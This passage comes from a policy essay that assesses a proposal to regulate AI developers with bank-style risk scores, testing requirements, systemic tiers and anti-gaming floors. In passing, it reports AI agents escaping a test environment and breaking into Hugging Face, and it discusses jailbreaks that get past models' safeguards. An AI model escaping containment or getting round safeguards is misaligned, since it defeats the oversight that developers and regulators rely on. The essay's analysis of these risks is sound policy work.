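The top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X is in it by the cautious estimate but not by the point estimate. Mehta attributes this to the company's partial disclosure of the agent's tools, which widened the range for autonomy. But even if the company proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious estimate would be 5.25 × 10²⁵, still above the threshold. The company would also have to narrow the range for reach to move Model X out of the top tier.

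Testing is the next step:

| Evaluator | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The top tier requires at least 1,000 weighted hours of testing, so Model X is 412 short. The company's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference, but the national institute could do it in 412 if it had full access. This gives the company a good reason to give outside testers full access. However, the measure is based on hours of testing, not on what the testers found, so a model with fifty known flaws can still pass.

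Model X also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75, because its good behaviour weakens during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Together, the three results lead to four controls:

- The model can send data only to approved destinations on the network.
- It loses its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit.
- The company cannot give it more users or tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier.

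These are sensible precautions, but the paper gives no rule for deriving them from the scores. If Model X had passed on robustness and failed only on testing hours, a company could not tell from the paper which controls it would not need. A real scheme would need such a rule, since companies and regulators would otherwise negotiate the safeguards for each model.

### The isolated model

Because ECAR multiplies its three factors, a very capable model with almost no reach gets a very low score. If the company restricted Model X until its reach was 0.001, its cautious estimate would fall to about 2.6 × 10²³, or 0.5% of the top-tier line. Mehta recognises the problem and proposes a small minimum value of R for highly capable models. The coordinator would also recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed.

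A small minimum does not help much. With a minimum of 0.05, Model X would score about 1.3 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the top-tier line. It would need a minimum of about 0.20 to stay in the top tier, which is higher than its estimated reach before the company isolated it.

Recalculating the score works when a company plans to connect a model to something new, but it comes too late when a model escapes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so a reach score based on their intended isolation would have been very low until the escape. It would be safer to estimate reach as if the isolation had failed, and to count isolation separately as a safeguard. ECAR would then be closer to a measure of inherent risk.

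### Important companies and shared failures

Scoring models individually can also understate a company's total risk. Ten internal agents with an ECAR of 4 × 10²⁵ each would all fall below the top tier, but their combined score would be eight times its threshold. Mehta therefore proposes an extra tier for "Systemically Important AI Institutions", modelled on the surcharge for important banks. It would cover companies whose failure or compromise would affect the rest of the industry because of their models' abilities, their share of computing power or the number of businesses that depend on them. Their safeguards would depend on the whole company's footprint. A published score determines which banks face the surcharge, but Mehta has not yet specified one for AI companies.

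The coordinator would also monitor links through which a problem could spread, such as shared base models, training data, cloud providers, testing tools, outside software and staff who move between companies. An alarm would go off if, for example, the same type of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) worked at two or more companies within one reporting period, or if several companies crossed a dangerous-capability threshold at about the same time.

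The jailbreak alarm would probably go off too often, because AISI has managed to get around the safeguards of different companies' models. The coordinator could reserve the alarm for jailbreaks that unlock a listed dangerous ability. Mehta accepts that the necessary measurements don't exist yet and points out that regulators needed decades of reports from banks before they could measure the links between banks.

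Some shared risks would trigger neither alarm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that macroprudential tools were designed for human failure, not for failures that emerge when AI agents interact. Two companies' agents might each behave well alone and still drive each other into a harmful loop, so someone has to test them together to find such problems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* recommends audits that compare errors across many models, which would also help with shared weaknesses that don't come from a common supplier.

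### Safeguards that tighten when progress is fast

The model for this part of the proposal is the credit-to-GDP gap, the sign of coming banking crises mentioned earlier. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains the calculation. A country divides all private debt outside the financial sector by its GDP, then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend. If the gap is 2 percentage points or less, the guide suggests no extra capital. At 10 points or more it suggests 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, the usual maximum. In between, the formula is

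extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

Suppose private debt is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 points, so the guide suggests extra capital equal to 1.25% of risk-weighted assets. For a bank with €800 billion of these assets, that is €10 billion.

Regulators do not have to follow the guide. The credit-to-GDP gap can rise simply because GDP has fallen, for instance, so the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) tells them to use their judgement and explain it publicly. Mehta's Capability Surge Index would have the same role. It would track how fast the combined ECAR of the most important AI companies is growing, their progress on standard tests of agents, and any dangerous-capability thresholds they cross. A jump in the index would not tighten the rules automatically, but the coordinator would have to give public reasons for its decision.

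Unlike the credit gap, the index can fail to reflect industry-wide increases because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. If every company's agents became twice as autonomous, no value of A would change and the combined ECAR would stay the same, so the tests of agents would have to reveal the increase. Worse, if only the leading system became twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, although it could do everything it did before. A fixed scale for autonomy would avoid both problems.

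The two measures also differ in coverage. The Basel Committee counts debt from every source, partly so that lending is still counted if it moves outside the banks. Mehta's index adds up scores only for designated companies, so it could miss a surge among smaller or foreign developers.

Timing also matters more for AI than for banks, which get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. In the earlier example, the longest task that the coding agent could complete doubled every four months, so in 12 months it would grow eightfold. Mehta therefore wants to measure growth over weeks or a few quarters, and to tighten controls at once after a dangerous test result. But the paper also recommends gradual changes, because companies might otherwise race to cross a line before stricter rules apply, or conceal their progress, and tightening controls at once brings back some of that incentive.

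The safeguards would become less strict when progress slowed. Mehta expects such rules to survive changes of government better than rules that only get stricter. That may be true, but slower progress does not make existing models safer. Only the extra safeguards for fast progress should be relaxed, while those based on a model's own scores should stay in place.

### Gaming the scores

Mehta calls gaming the most structurally important way the scheme could fail, and banking provides good evidence for this concern. After 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of default risk to calculate their capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual approval to compare estimates for the same borrower in the same year. The estimated probability of default was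 22–29% lower when a bank's capital requirement depended on it. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

Closer supervision helped. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that a European Central Bank review from 2016 to 2021 produced over 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, but large differences between banks remained.

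Basel III therefore added an output floor, which requires a bank's risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the regulator's standard method. In the Basel Committee's example, a bank calculates risk-weighted assets of 76 with its own models and 140 with the standard method. It must use the floor of 0.725 × 140 = 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs 8.12 in capital instead of 6.08. The floor is a minimum, although Mehta describes it as a cap on the banks' own figures. The Canadian questionnaire has a similar limit, since safeguards can lower a system's score by at most 15%.

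For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. Publishing both scores is a particularly good idea because it would make large differences obvious. The tables need more care, because if they gave Model X a score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ and the company could report as little as 72.5% of that, its score could fall to 4.6 × 10²⁵, just below the top tier. Mehta has not set a percentage, but an AI scheme might need one above 72.5%, or no discount at all near a tier boundary.

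Mehta also uses averages over time to stop companies from adjusting their figures for a single date, as some banks do at the end of the year. Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that the most important banks made year-end cuts roughly twice as large as other banks did, and that the cuts were largest at banks close to a boundary or with a high surcharge.

A company could raise its robustness score every month by training its model on the standard tests, and averaging the scores would not prevent this. The coordinator would need to keep its tests secret and replace them often.

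A floor can lose political support even if it works. In the EU, banks are lobbying to weaken the output floor, which will not reach 72.5% there until 2030, 13 years after regulators agreed on it.

### Misuse by government

A coordinator that collects evidence of dangerous abilities could use it to spy on companies, demand secret access to their models or punish those that fall out of favour. Mehta gives this danger unusual attention for a proposal of this kind and suggests five protections:

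- legal limits on how officials may use the reports
- reports that leave out model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details
- an oversight board with members from companies and civil society
- a right to challenge decisions in court
- an expiry date, after which the legislature must renew the scheme.

A case from June 2026 shows the pressure that rules linking risk scores to safeguards would have to withstand. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company disabled them for every customer to ensure it complied. The government was concerned about reported methods of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's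 *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government had not published its reasons. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The order may have been justified, but it used export rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security administers, as the Harvard Law Review explains. Mehta wants companies to report to the same bureau. A company reporting a new jailbreak would have to consider that it might receive a similar order in response. Limits on the use of reports would help only if they also stopped officials from acting on the reports under other laws, which would prevent some legitimate emergency measures. It seems better to send reports to an office with no power over exports.

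Courts are slower. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models. A judge in California found in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The export order lasted 18 days, so a court challenge at that speed would have ended long after the order did.

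Mehta's replies to other dangers also leave gaps:

| Danger | Mehta's main replies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Companies gain influence over the regulator | Waiting periods before officials can join companies; disclosure of private meetings; technical staff in government | Government has to compete with the companies for those staff |
| Compliance costs protect large companies | Lighter duties for small developers; free tools; grants | Growing companies have a reason to stay just outside the strictest tier |
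| Developers move to countries with weak rules | Shared minimum standards; export controls | The United States has no general federal reporting law to build on |
| Risky work goes underground | Rules aimed only at leading developers and large computing providers | Companies that refuse to comply are outside the paper's scope |

Mehta also raises a more basic objection, that ratios and tiers could look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Accountants can audit a bank's balance sheet, but there is no equivalent for a model's abilities. Markets constantly reassess how risky a bank is. A central bank can lend to a bank in a crisis, but nobody can step in similarly once a dangerous model has spread. Mehta proposes treating the scores as estimates and testing them in exercises, such as a simulated theft of a model. These exercises would be useful for measuring how fast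 people respond, but they would not show whether models with a higher ECAR cause more harm.

### A fixed list or a risk budget

Once a system has a class, a regulator can either require a fixed list of safeguards for that class or set a risk budget, a maximum level of remaining risk that the developer must stay within but may meet by its own means. In an Oxford memo, Caputo and colleagues see advantages in both. A budget lets developers use what they know about their own systems and rewards them for inventing cheaper safeguards. A list may be better while the science is immature, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against risk.

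Banking also uses both approaches. Its standard method resembles a list, and the banks' own models resemble a budget. Behn and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules may backfire when misconduct is hard to detect. This is a serious concern for AI, because outsiders know much less about the effect of a safeguard than about how often borrowers default.

The earlier estimate for misuse of the coding agent was an expected loss of €1 million a year. Suppose the regulator allows €400,000 and the developer can choose from three safeguards with independent effects. The numbers are invented.

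| Safeguard | Estimated cut in expected loss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on users | 60% | €100,000 |
| Live monitoring | 50% | €300,000 |
| Better training to refuse attacks | 20% | €500,000 |

With a risk budget, the developer would choose identity checks alone, which bring the expected loss down to €400,000. A list that required all three safeguards would bring it down to €160,000 but cost €900,000. The extra €800,000 would prevent only a further €240,000 of expected losses, so the budget is better if the estimates are right.

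Suppose identity checks cut the loss by only 30% because criminals use stolen documents. The developer with a budget would leave a loss of €700,000, far above the limit, while the developer with a list would leave €280,000. The list costs more but still works when one of the estimates is badly wrong.

A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a few safeguards and leaving the rest to the developer. The memo suggests that protection against theft of a model's weights might be worth requiring at any cost. If the regulator also required live monitoring of the coding agent and the developer added identity checks, the monitoring and checks would together cost €400,000 a year. The expected loss would be €200,000 if the identity checks worked as planned and €350,000 if they were only half as effective, so the agent would stay within its limit either way.
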